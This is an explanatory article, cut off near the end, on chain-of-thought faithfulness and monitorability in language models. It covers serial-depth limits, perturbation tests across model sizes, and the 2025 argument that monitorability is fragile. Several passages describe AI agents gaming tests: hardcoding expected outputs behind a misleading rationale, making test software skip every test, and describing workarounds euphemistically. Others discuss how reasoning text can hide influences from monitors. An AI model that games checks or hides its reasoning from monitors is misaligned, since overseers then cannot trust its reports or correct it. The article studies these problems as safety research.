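# Chain-of-thought faithfulness and monitorability: training choices, scale and the case for differential research

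## What do faithfulness and monitorability mean?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers a question or takes an action. Since late 2024, AI developers have trained reasoning models to write long CoTs, sometimes thousands of words, because this improves their answers.

The text can also be used for safety. A monitor, which can be a person or a second model, reads it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task or deceive a user. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of a newer one in training and flagged the cases where the newer model rigged its programming tests. GPT-4o caught far more of these cases with the CoT than with the model's actions alone.

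A monitor of this kind is only as good as the text it reads. Developers may be able to keep that text true and useful through how they build and train their models, or it may become less so as models grow more capable, whatever developers do. Which of these is right also affects whether keeping the text true and useful is a sensible target for differential research, meaning work chosen because it advances safety more than it advances general capabilities.

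### Why a model needs to write things down

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer recomputes those numbers, using the numbers for earlier tokens as well. These intermediate numbers are called activations. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The model appends that token to the text and runs the stack again.

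A forward pass can do many computations in parallel but few in sequence, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have finished. Suppose a model has to square a number, take the remainder after dividing by a very large number whose factors are unknown, and repeat this on the result a thousand times. As far as anyone knows, parallel computation can't shorten this task, because each step needs the result of the one before, so a model that tries to do it in one forward pass runs out of layers.

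Writing each remainder down removes the limit because the CoT serves as working memory. The written token enters at the first layer, so the next pass starts from where the last one ended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the only way information in a transformer gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

The point also has a mathematical version. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ if it writes no intermediate steps. This class excludes even deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps and a modest allowance for width, such a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can. With no limit on the number of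 steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, a result surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not settle how much a particular model can do in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For a standard transformer, this depth grows as $O(L(\log T + \log D))$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens in the text and $D$ the length of the list of numbers for each token. Depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, while extra width adds hardly any. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound rises only 2.6-fold, from 4,490 operations at 1 billion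 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 11,662 at 27 billion. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition and finds that depth in open-weight models mostly tracks the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. Depth only sets an upper limit, so a better-trained model may get more done with the same depth.

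Models first learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their reasoning roughly as people do. This doesn't guarantee that a human can follow the text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues observe that a transformer must use its CoT as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand the CoT by default. They distinguish the *necessity* of using the CoT from a *propensity* to reason in writing on tasks the model could do without it. Monitoring that relies on this propensity can still catch problems, but the propensity could change.

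### What training does to the text

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives scores, and an algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. A model's number of parameters is normally fixed by the end of pretraining, because RL starts from the pretrained model and doesn't change its size, but extra compute can now go largely to RL. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model for which Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, until training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining had.

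The effect of training on the reasoning text depends heavily on what is rewarded. Outcome-based RL scores only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The reasoning then changes only insofar as some ways of reasoning lead to better results, and the model has no incentive to leave an objectionable plan out of the text. If developers instead reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, they put direct optimization pressure on it, and the model can earn reward by writing what the developers want to see. Training final answers to please human raters can also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. This is called indirect optimization pressure.

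### Three properties and one rigged test

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually caused the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, borrow an older definition, on which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways a text can be unfaithful. The answer may have been fixed before the reasoning began, which makes the text a rationalization. The model may need the extra forward passes it gets from writing, even though the words reflect none of the work done in them. Or the model may hide content in its choice of words (steganography). Researchers cannot yet read a model's reasoning directly from its activations, so they test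 faithfulness by interfering with the written text. For example, if they cut the reasoning off halfway and the answer stays the same, the missing half probably did not produce it.

*Legibility* is how easily a human or another model can read and follow the text, and it is much easier to score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to grade legibility from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow), and separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. Five reasoning models from 2025 got at least 95% of the possible marks on both. But a muddled or uninformative text can earn full marks for legibility, and neither grade measures whether the written steps produced the answer.

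*Monitorability* is the degree to which an observer can predict properties of interest, such as misbehaviour, from what a model writes and does. It is called CoT monitorability when the observer relies on the reasoning text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that monitorability increases with both the monitor's ability and how much the model reveals. OpenAI's score depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

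An invented example shows how faithfulness and monitorability can differ. A coding agent has to repair a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers. The function adds up the letters and ignores the subtraction rule, so XIV comes out as 16. The tests check XIV, XL and MCMXC. The agent adds three lines that return 14, 40 and 1990 for those inputs. Every test now passes, but XIX still comes out as 21. Programmers call this special-casing, and the auditing instructions in *TestJack* (2026) recommend checking for it by changing the input slightly.

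Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning, "I can't get the subtraction rule to work. The tests only use three numerals, so I'll return the expected values for those." If that is what it did and why, the text is legible and faithful, and any monitor would flag it.

Now suppose the same edit came with this reasoning: "Subtractive numerals are irregular, so a lookup table for common ones is the cleanest design." The reasoning is legible but unfaithful, because the model put the three numerals in the table only because the tests contain them. A monitor given only the reasoning will probably miss this, while one also given the code and the tests has a fair chance of catching it.

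Or suppose the agent wrote only "Rule too fiddly. Three test inputs. Hardcode." This is a poor record of the computation because it omits which repairs the agent tried, why they failed and how it found the tests, but the monitor still has everything it needs to catch the hardcoding.

Real cases look much like this. In the 2025 work with GPT-4o as monitor, OpenAI published the reasoning of an agent that spelled out how to make the test software skip every test, and then did it. The euphemistic version appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra often described its workaround as normal modularization of the code, while its predecessor wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

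Evidence for one property does not carry over to another, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to show this in both directions in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In their first study, models analysed code for security holes. Suppressing an internal signal associated with the stated reasoning changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals, which is some evidence, though not strong, that the reasoning mattered to the answer. Yet a jury of three models, given the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In the second study, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. However, a rule that used only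 the final answer did equally well, which weakens this result.

Necessity does not close the gap either. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave small open models diagnosis problems that they had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a CoT. They then compared answers with and without a given fact about the patient. If $p_1$ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ the rate without it, then at least

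$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers owe something to that fact. With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, $R$ is one fifth. On a hard medical task the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers by this measure, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. The likely explanation goes back to the forward pass. A model may need many written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another influence slips in during a single pass. No text could list every influence without transcribing the whole computation, so the reasonable demand is that it mention the main ones, and here it did not. The experiments concern benign influences on small models. An elaborate plan to deceive would take more steps, and ought to be harder to leave out.

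### What "scale" can mean

When people say that monitorability rises or falls "with scale", they may mean any of three things. The first is the size of the model, in parameters and pretraining compute. More parameters mean more computation per token, which, as OpenAI notes, gives the model more opportunity to do its reasoning in activations and less need to write it out. The second is the amount of RL, which could make the text less like ordinary language or teach the model to use its reasoning better. The third is the length of the reasoning when someone uses the model, which developers can often adjust after training. Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read. A new release usually changes all three, so a drop in monitorability from one model to the next does not by itself show which change caused it.

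### Two hypotheses

According to the *choice hypothesis*, monitorability follows from developers' decisions about architecture, training data, what to reward and how hard to push for short reasoning. If this is right, two equally capable models with different training should differ in monitorability. If monitorability declines, it should be possible to find the cause and reverse the decline by undoing it. A developer who kept to a good recipe could keep making models more capable without losing much monitorability.

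The *capability hypothesis* is that monitorability falls as models improve, largely regardless of how they are trained. As a model gets better at working without written reasoning (its no-CoT capability), fewer tasks require it to write anything down. A more capable model may also be better at controlling what it writes. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Lanham and colleagues found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. The hypothesis predicts that monitorability will fall at every leading developer, that the fall will track no-CoT capability, and that good practice can delay it but not prevent it.

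Korbak and colleagues, who called monitorability fragile in a 2025 position paper, allow for both. One can also be true of propensity and the other of necessity. Propensity is a habit, which training can presumably strengthen or weaken. Necessity depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. AI progress tends to increase that amount, although the choice of architecture also matters.

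It is hard to tell whether capability or training choices make models harder to monitor, because capability itself results from training choices. Davies and Bearman report that by October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all disclosed new difficulties in monitoring their latest models. The capability hypothesis predicts this, but the three companies use similar methods and might have made the same training mistake. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training, and it found that the model's greater control over its CoT went together with greater capability without a CoT. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI's explanation leaves out the pretraining data, which may by now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring the CoT. A cleaner test would vary capability while keeping the training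 recipe fixed, and comparing models that differ only in size comes close to that.

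## Is the reasoning of larger models less faithful?

The capability hypothesis relies heavily on the 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues from a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. But the finding is based on one simple measurement, and later work casts doubt on whether that measurement captures faithfulness at all.

### Four ways to interfere with the text

Lanham and colleagues altered the CoT in four ways and recorded how each change affected the answer. Each alteration tests for one kind of unfaithfulness, so a model could pass all four tests and still be unfaithful in some other way.

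The researchers ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. It was not a reasoning model in today's sense. They told it to think step by step, and it wrote four sentences on average before they asked for its final answer. They collected 100 CoTs for each question.

In the early answering test, researchers cut the CoT off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. An unchanged answer suggests that the missing sentences were post-hoc, meaning the model wrote them after its conclusion was settled.

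In the test that added mistakes, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population with at least four. It multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% in this reasoning to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written reasoning clearly affected the answer in this case. If the model had still answered 7.2%, that would have suggested it was ignoring what it had written.

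The filler test replaces the whole CoT with rows of dots to see whether the extra forward passes alone improve accuracy. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on a couple.

Finally, a model that had not seen the question paraphrased the beginning of the CoT, and the original model continued from the new wording. If the original model's choice of words had carried hidden information, the paraphrase would have destroyed it and lowered accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so this model, at least, showed little sign of hidden computation or private codes.

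The effects of cutting and corrupting the text varied widely across the eight multiple-choice tasks. The last two columns of this table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened (0 is never, 1 is always).

| Task | Content | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
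| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
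| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Having a CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. To the researchers' surprise, these scores had little to do with how much the CoT improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the CoT raised accuracy by only one point, yet the scores are the second highest, presumably because the model followed its reasoning to different answers that were no better. Scores are generally higher on tasks where the model is less accurate, with the two hardest tasks at the top and the three easiest at the bottom.

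### From 810 million to 175 billion parameters

Running every test on every model size would have taken too much computing power. For the size comparison, Lanham and colleagues therefore used only the extreme case of early answering, in which the model gets no CoT at all. The score is the share of questions that a model $M$ answers the same way with and without its reasoning:

$$U(M, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{NoCoT}(M, x) = \mathrm{CoT}(M, x)\right]$$

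Here $D$ is the set of questions, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A high $U$ counts as unfaithful, because the model would have given the same answer anyway. The researchers defended this shortcut by pointing out that it ranks the eight tasks in much the same order as the fuller tests do. That is some support, but a score can rank tasks correctly for one model without correctly ranking different models on the same task.

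On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model, so measured faithfulness on those tasks rose up to about 13 billion parameters and then fell. The exceptions to this pattern were AQuA and LogiQA, the two hardest tasks. The researchers suspected that the smallest models were not capable enough to use a CoT, since models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from one.

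Lanham and colleagues then repeated the comparison on addition, where they could control the difficulty. The models had to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, without multiple-choice options. For every type of sum, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of any given size did so more often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks.

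Prompting also affected such scores. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a post by Anthropic researchers about this and a companion paper, reports that prompting a model to break a question into subquestions made its answers depend more on the reasoning text, without changing the model's size or training.

### How accuracy drives the score

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly without a CoT and 97% with one. It is wrong on 5% without a CoT and 3% with one, so it must be right both times on at least 92%. Each question has only one correct answer, so the two answers match on all of those. The model's $U$ is therefore at least 92%, which makes it look highly unfaithful even if it worked through every problem in its CoT and reported each step truthfully.

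In general, if $a$ is the accuracy without a CoT and $b$ the accuracy with one, then

$$U \geq a + b - 1.$$

A model that is right 50% of the time without reasoning and 60% with it could have a $U$ anywhere from 10% to 90%, so the measure can provide at least some information. For the 95% model, the range is 92% to 98%. Anthropic's figures show the same narrowing. The largest model was right on 96% of ARC-Easy both with and without reasoning, so $U$ had to be at least 92%, whereas its accuracies on AQuA, 28% and 43%, set no minimum. Larger models are generally more accurate on a fixed set of questions, so the minimum $U$ rises with size.

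Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, showed how much this matters in practice. They had no access to the full series of Anthropic models, so they repeated the experiment on three families that anyone can download: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion).

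Llama 2 partly reproduced the original pattern. Its scores generally rose with size, but the rise began at 7 billion parameters, and faithfulness did not peak at 13 billion. On ARC-Easy, its answers with and without a CoT matched on 76% of questions at 7 billion parameters, 83% at 13 billion and 92% at 70 billion. But its accuracy without a CoT was nearly the same as its match rate at each size (75%, 84% and 92%). On AQuA, the match rate instead fell from 46% in the smallest Llama to 39% in the largest, which also gained the most from reasoning (from 26% to 35% correct). So even within one model family, whether the larger model looked more or less faithful depended on the task.

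The Pythia models also showed the rise and fall in faithfulness, with the turning point at 1 billion parameters. The smallest ones looked unfaithful because they kept choosing the same letter. The 70-million-parameter model gave matching answers on every ARC-Easy question but got only 23% right. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A in the original order, it scored 100%, but its score fell to 26% when the researchers shuffled the options.

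To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues asked each model every question twice without a CoT, with the options in a different order the second time. The normalising term $N$ is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter both times, and the corrected score is

$$U_{\text{norm}}(M, D) = \frac{U(M, D)}{N(M, D)}.$$

The corrected score is the ratio of how often a model keeps its answer when it gets a CoT ($U$) to how often it keeps its letter when the options are reordered ($N$), so it isn't a percentage. A model that always picks A has $U = 1$ and $N = 1$, so it scores 1. One that guesses at random among four options has about 0.25 for both and also scores 1. A capable model follows the correct option to its new letter, so its $N$ is only about 0.25, and with a $U$ of 0.92 it scores about 3.7.

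The correction removed most of the small models' apparent unfaithfulness, but the rise in Llama 2 remained. Accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the corrected score ($R^2 = 0.74$), compared with almost none before the correction ($R^2 = 0.025$). The link had been hidden because tiny models that kept choosing the same letter had low accuracy and high scores. Bentham and colleagues object that if the score measured faithfulness, any model that solves a task well would almost automatically count as unfaithful on that task.

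Their objection weakens the evidence that faithfulness falls with size, but it doesn't show that faithfulness holds steady. They themselves suggest that larger models may already hold in their parameters the information that a CoT would spell out, and may use it without writing it down. Their experiment on addition problems doesn't settle the matter either. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model looked the most faithful on both two-digit and three-digit sums, so the most faithful size did not change with difficulty, but three sizes are too few to detect a small shift.

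Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had already conceded much of this in the online discussion of the Anthropic post. He wrote that the results did not clearly show faithfulness going down with size, "just that there's less affirmative evidence for faithfulness at larger model sizes". This was partly because of the metric, under which a model has to make mistakes to show that it uses its reasoning, so a model that rarely makes any is hard to assess. Bowman still thought that the reasoning of large models was post-hoc in some sense, since deleting it made so little difference, but he saw no evidence in these experiments that the text misleads readers about how the model reached its answer.

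Another participant proposed comparing models of different sizes at points in training where they perform equally well. This would separate the effect of size from the effect of accuracy, which neither the Anthropic comparison nor the replication does. Separating the two would matter less for deciding which models to trust, because developers make models larger to make them better.

### Testing one step at a time

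Bowman also suggested running the adding-mistakes test across model sizes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a similar test, mainly to compare tasks of different difficulty. They took CoTs that had led to correct answers, corrupted a single step, and made the model continue from that point. In Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these was 87%, 75% and 58% respectively, so it relied more on its written reasoning on harder tasks.

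The kind of error does not seem to explain the gap between these tasks. The researchers had changed numbers and operations on GSM8K and inserted false claims on the others. When they swapped the two, false claims in GSM8K carried through only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Hard carried through 64.5% of the time. A check by human annotators shrank the overall gap, because the scoring had counted some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, the annotators found that errors carried through in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

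How hard a task is depends on the model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was less accurate than Gemma 2 on all these tasks and followed corrupted steps more often on every one, up to 65.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. The two models are about the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Training matters as well. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 was also less accurate than Gemma 2 on all three sets, yet it followed the corrupted step in only 16.8% of BIG-Bench Hard cases.

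That does not necessarily mean the DeepSeek model's reasoning is more decorative, because an answer can survive a corrupted step in two ways. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and fixed it, for example by remarking that the problem gives 3 and not 7. In the second case, it has read its own text. People can tell the two apart fairly well. Two annotators working separately agreed on 97% of 500 sampled cases. But Jia and Mu's full results rely on an AI judge, which was far less dependable. Under four different sets of instructions, it attributed anywhere from 4% to 89% of surviving answers to the model ignoring the step. The rate of wrong answers did not depend on these instructions, but Jia and Mu did not measure it in any model with 70 billion parameters or more.

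In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) intervened on the model's internal activations. Their questions chain together facts about made-up words, so the model can't answer from memory. In an invented example, the model is told that Dax's mentor is Wug and that Wug's rival is Blick, and asked for the rival of Dax's mentor. The model writes "Step 1: Wug". The researchers then overwrite the activations at that word with activations from a second run, in which Dax's mentor was Fep. If the final answer switches to Fep's rival, the model was using the step it had written. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, since an intervention that merely disrupts the model could also change the answer.

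In Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the answer switched as predicted 76.9% of the time, against 11.3% when the researchers pasted the same activations somewhere else. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, it switched 54.8% of the time. As the chains grew from two facts to six, the smaller model's rate fell from 68% to 30%, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. In this experiment, then, the larger model used its written steps more. Two small models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the rising part of Lanham and colleagues' curve, where models get better at using a CoT as they get larger.

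The same experiment also suggests that the older tests, which edit the text of a step, can overstate how much a model uses its reasoning. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the words of a step instead of the activations, the 4-billion-parameter model's answer switched 88.2% of the time. Editing the text overstated the model's use of its steps by about 11 points overall and by 20 points on the shortest chains. A model may react to a visible inconsistency in its text even if it would not otherwise have used that step.

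Even when a model uses its reasoning, it may not use all of it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely each answer was after every reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. Typically the model moved between provisional guesses, then settled on an answer well before the reasoning ended, often within a single step. Later steps did not change the answer's probability, and the researchers could shorten the reasoning by up to 55% with hardly any loss of performance.

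Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found much the same in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The activations and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In most mismatches, the model had already settled on the answer but kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy practically unchanged, which suggests that the model did not use them.

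Size had no consistent effect on this agreement. Among the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, it was 72% at 7 billion parameters, 50% at 14 billion and 66% at 32 billion. The task made a far bigger difference, with the 32-billion model reaching 90% on a set of exam questions and 4% on a planning task. Li, Yang and colleagues also compared these models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. This training lowered agreement at 32 billion parameters, raised it at 14 billion and hardly changed it at 7 billion, and they caution against inferring a simple scaling law from the results. Agreement in timing is also a demanding standard, because someone who sees early on how a proof will end and then writes it out properly would fail it too.

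### Not needing the text is different from misreporting

On a fixed set of questions, larger models tend to need their written reasoning less, at least once they are capable enough to use it. That part of the 2023 result still holds, and it supports the capability hypothesis as far as necessity is concerned. But it is little evidence of whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. For example, a large model may have the answer to 264 + 964, one of the problems Lanham and colleagues used, before it writes anything, and then write out the addition in stages. Those stages may match what happened in its activations, or they may be a schoolbook method it never used. $U$ is the same in both cases. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and Jia and Mu likewise note that their test only shows whether the text affects the answer,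 not whether it reflects the computation behind it.

To detect a false account of how a model reached its answer, researchers need a different kind of experiment, in which they know of something that influenced the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Bowman recommended such tests for further work on scale, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports one that used hints inserted into the questions.

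For monitoring, though, it is already a problem if a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning. One reader of the 2023 post objected that nobody will choose a smaller model for the sake of faithful reasoning, and that the most capable models are the ones people most need to monitor. One of the researchers replied that people give better models harder tasks. Some of the addition problems were hard enough that even the largest model depended on its reasoning, and there will probably always be tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Jia and Mu's results support this for small models. But the reply holds only if misbehaviour is as hard for the model as the task. A coding agent may need pages of reasoning to repair a program but none to see that it could hardcode the answers to the tests.

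## Why did researchers in 2025 call monitorability fragile?

A monitor can read a model's plan if the model writes it out, either because it has to or because it tends to. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that both reasons often apply to current models, but that neither was sure to last. Their position paper's full title calls CoT monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

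The paper was unusual because researchers from competing AI companies publicly agreed that monitorability could be lost. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote it with advice from Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. The roughly 40 authors also came from Meta, Amazon and research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper but were not authors. The paper did not commit any of the companies to anything.

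### A proposal from 2022

The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2022 Tamera Lanham, who later led the Anthropic study of faithfulness and model size, proposed making a language model think out loud and using its reasoning for oversight, which she called externalized reasoning oversight. At the time, people mostly got models to reason step by step by prompting them to.

Lanham thought the plan needed tests of whether a model's reasoning was authentic, models that could pass those tests, and a way to oversee what they wrote. She suggested, among other things, building models with fewer layers, which could compute less internally and would depend more on the text. Once the reasoning was authentic, developers could block actions that followed from objectionable reasoning, or train the model to reason acceptably. She warned that such training might teach the model to hide its reasoning instead.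 A reader added that rewarding correct conclusions would pull the text away from human language, because a model would tend to pack more into each token than people do. The 2025 paper also raises both concerns.

By 2025, developers had built models that reasoned in text, and they had done so for commercial reasons. Korbak (2025) recalled in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, that ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read. He called it luck that things had turned out differently.

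### The argument step by step

The argument of the 2025 paper runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence before it has to write a token.
2. Sufficiently hard tasks need more than that, and many seriously harmful plans are hard tasks.
3. People can by default understand what the model writes.
4. Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do without writing.
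5. A monitor that reads the CoT can therefore catch much of the misbehaviour of current models.
6. Further training or a change of architecture could make the text unreadable, misleading or unnecessary.
7. Developers should therefore measure monitorability and take it into account when they build, train and release models.

A model's architecture sets the limit on its sequential computation. Sheffield and colleagues define their version of opaque serial depth so that ordinary post-training, including RL, does not change it, and a developer can calculate it before training starts.

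The claim that hard tasks exceed the limit rests partly on theory. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems can't be solved much faster by working in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses a series of actions with partly random results. If the conjecture is right, a model should struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. Experiments also provide some support. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports results for small transformers trained on tasks such as repeated squaring. The models needed only a few layers when they used a CoT, but without one they needed a great many or failed altogether.

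A developer cannot determine from the theory or these experiments whether a particular act of sabotage is hard enough to require a CoT. Korbak and colleagues accepted that some dangerous actions would not require one.

Even when a task does require a CoT, the monitor may be looking for something that does not, as in the diagnosis problems that Bürger and colleagues used. They therefore distinguish four levels of necessity:

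- **Level 0:** The model may be able to answer without a CoT, so the text may be a rationalization.
- **Level 1:** The model needs the CoT to reach its answer, but the property of interest can enter separately.
- **Level 2:** The model can't process the property separately from the written computation, but the property may only bias many steps slightly.
- **Level 3:** The model has to spend a number of consecutive forward passes mainly on the property itself.

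In their experiments, monitoring failed at all three levels below level 3. They expect it to work at level 3, but only if the number of passes is large enough, nobody has trained against the text, the model has little control over its reasoning, and the text is still legible. They think an earlier Google DeepMind experiment by Scott Emmons and others, in which monitoring worked almost perfectly, was probably at this level. If they are right, the need to reason in text offers protection against a model that has to work out a long plan to deceive its users, but much less against one whose judgement is slightly biased throughout.

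Researchers in 2025 had observed that people could read models' chains of thought, but nothing in the transformer architecture forces a model to use words as English speakers do. Models pick up that habit in pretraining, whereas RL trains them to use the text to solve problems. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that RL still shaped the reasoning less than pretraining did, but said this might change if developers scaled RL up a lot.

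Models' tendency to write out reasoning they don't need was also an observation. Korbak called the case for necessity "more theoretical" and the case for propensity "more empirical", citing evidence that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. He also thought that researchers overstate how unfaithful CoTs are because they test models on tasks that don't require one. That criticism is reasonable when those tests are used as evidence about hard tasks. But hardcoding the answers to a test can be easy enough that a model doesn't need a CoT, and a monitor can then rely only on propensity.

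The claim that monitorability could decline was mostly a forecast. The main exception was the effect of direct training pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI had already shown in experiments could lead to obfuscation.

### Which threats can a developer avoid?

Korbak and colleagues described four ways monitorability could be lost. Developers can choose to avoid some of them, but others are hard to separate from making models more capable.

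**Drift away from plain language** comes closest to being a result of scaling itself. Outcome-based RL rewards reasoning that leads to good results, whether or not a person can follow it, so enough of it might gradually lead models to stop reasoning in ordinary English. Korbak said in his talk that models were already using some words in odd ways, but that it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring. Davies and Bearman give a later example, in which OpenAI reported a case of misbehaving agents and printed plain-language interpretations beside their reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

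Developers have some choice over whether a model's reasoning stays grammatical. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said he expected reasoning to keep good grammar by default, unless developers also trained models to keep it short. Another participant had the impression that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models wrote less grammatically than Google's and perhaps Anthropic's. Nobody in the exchange had measured this. But if pressure for brevity makes reasoning less grammatical, developers can relax that pressure and accept longer reasoning.

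**Direct optimization pressure** is avoidable, since a developer can leave the reasoning out of the reward. Penalising bad thoughts is tempting because it may well reduce the misbehaviour a company can see, which looks like progress even if the model has only learned to hide the rest. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may also mean giving up a safety benefit. Korbak and colleagues found it plausible, "though far from clear", that rewarding good reasoning steps could make models substantially better aligned, so they did not call for an absolute ban.

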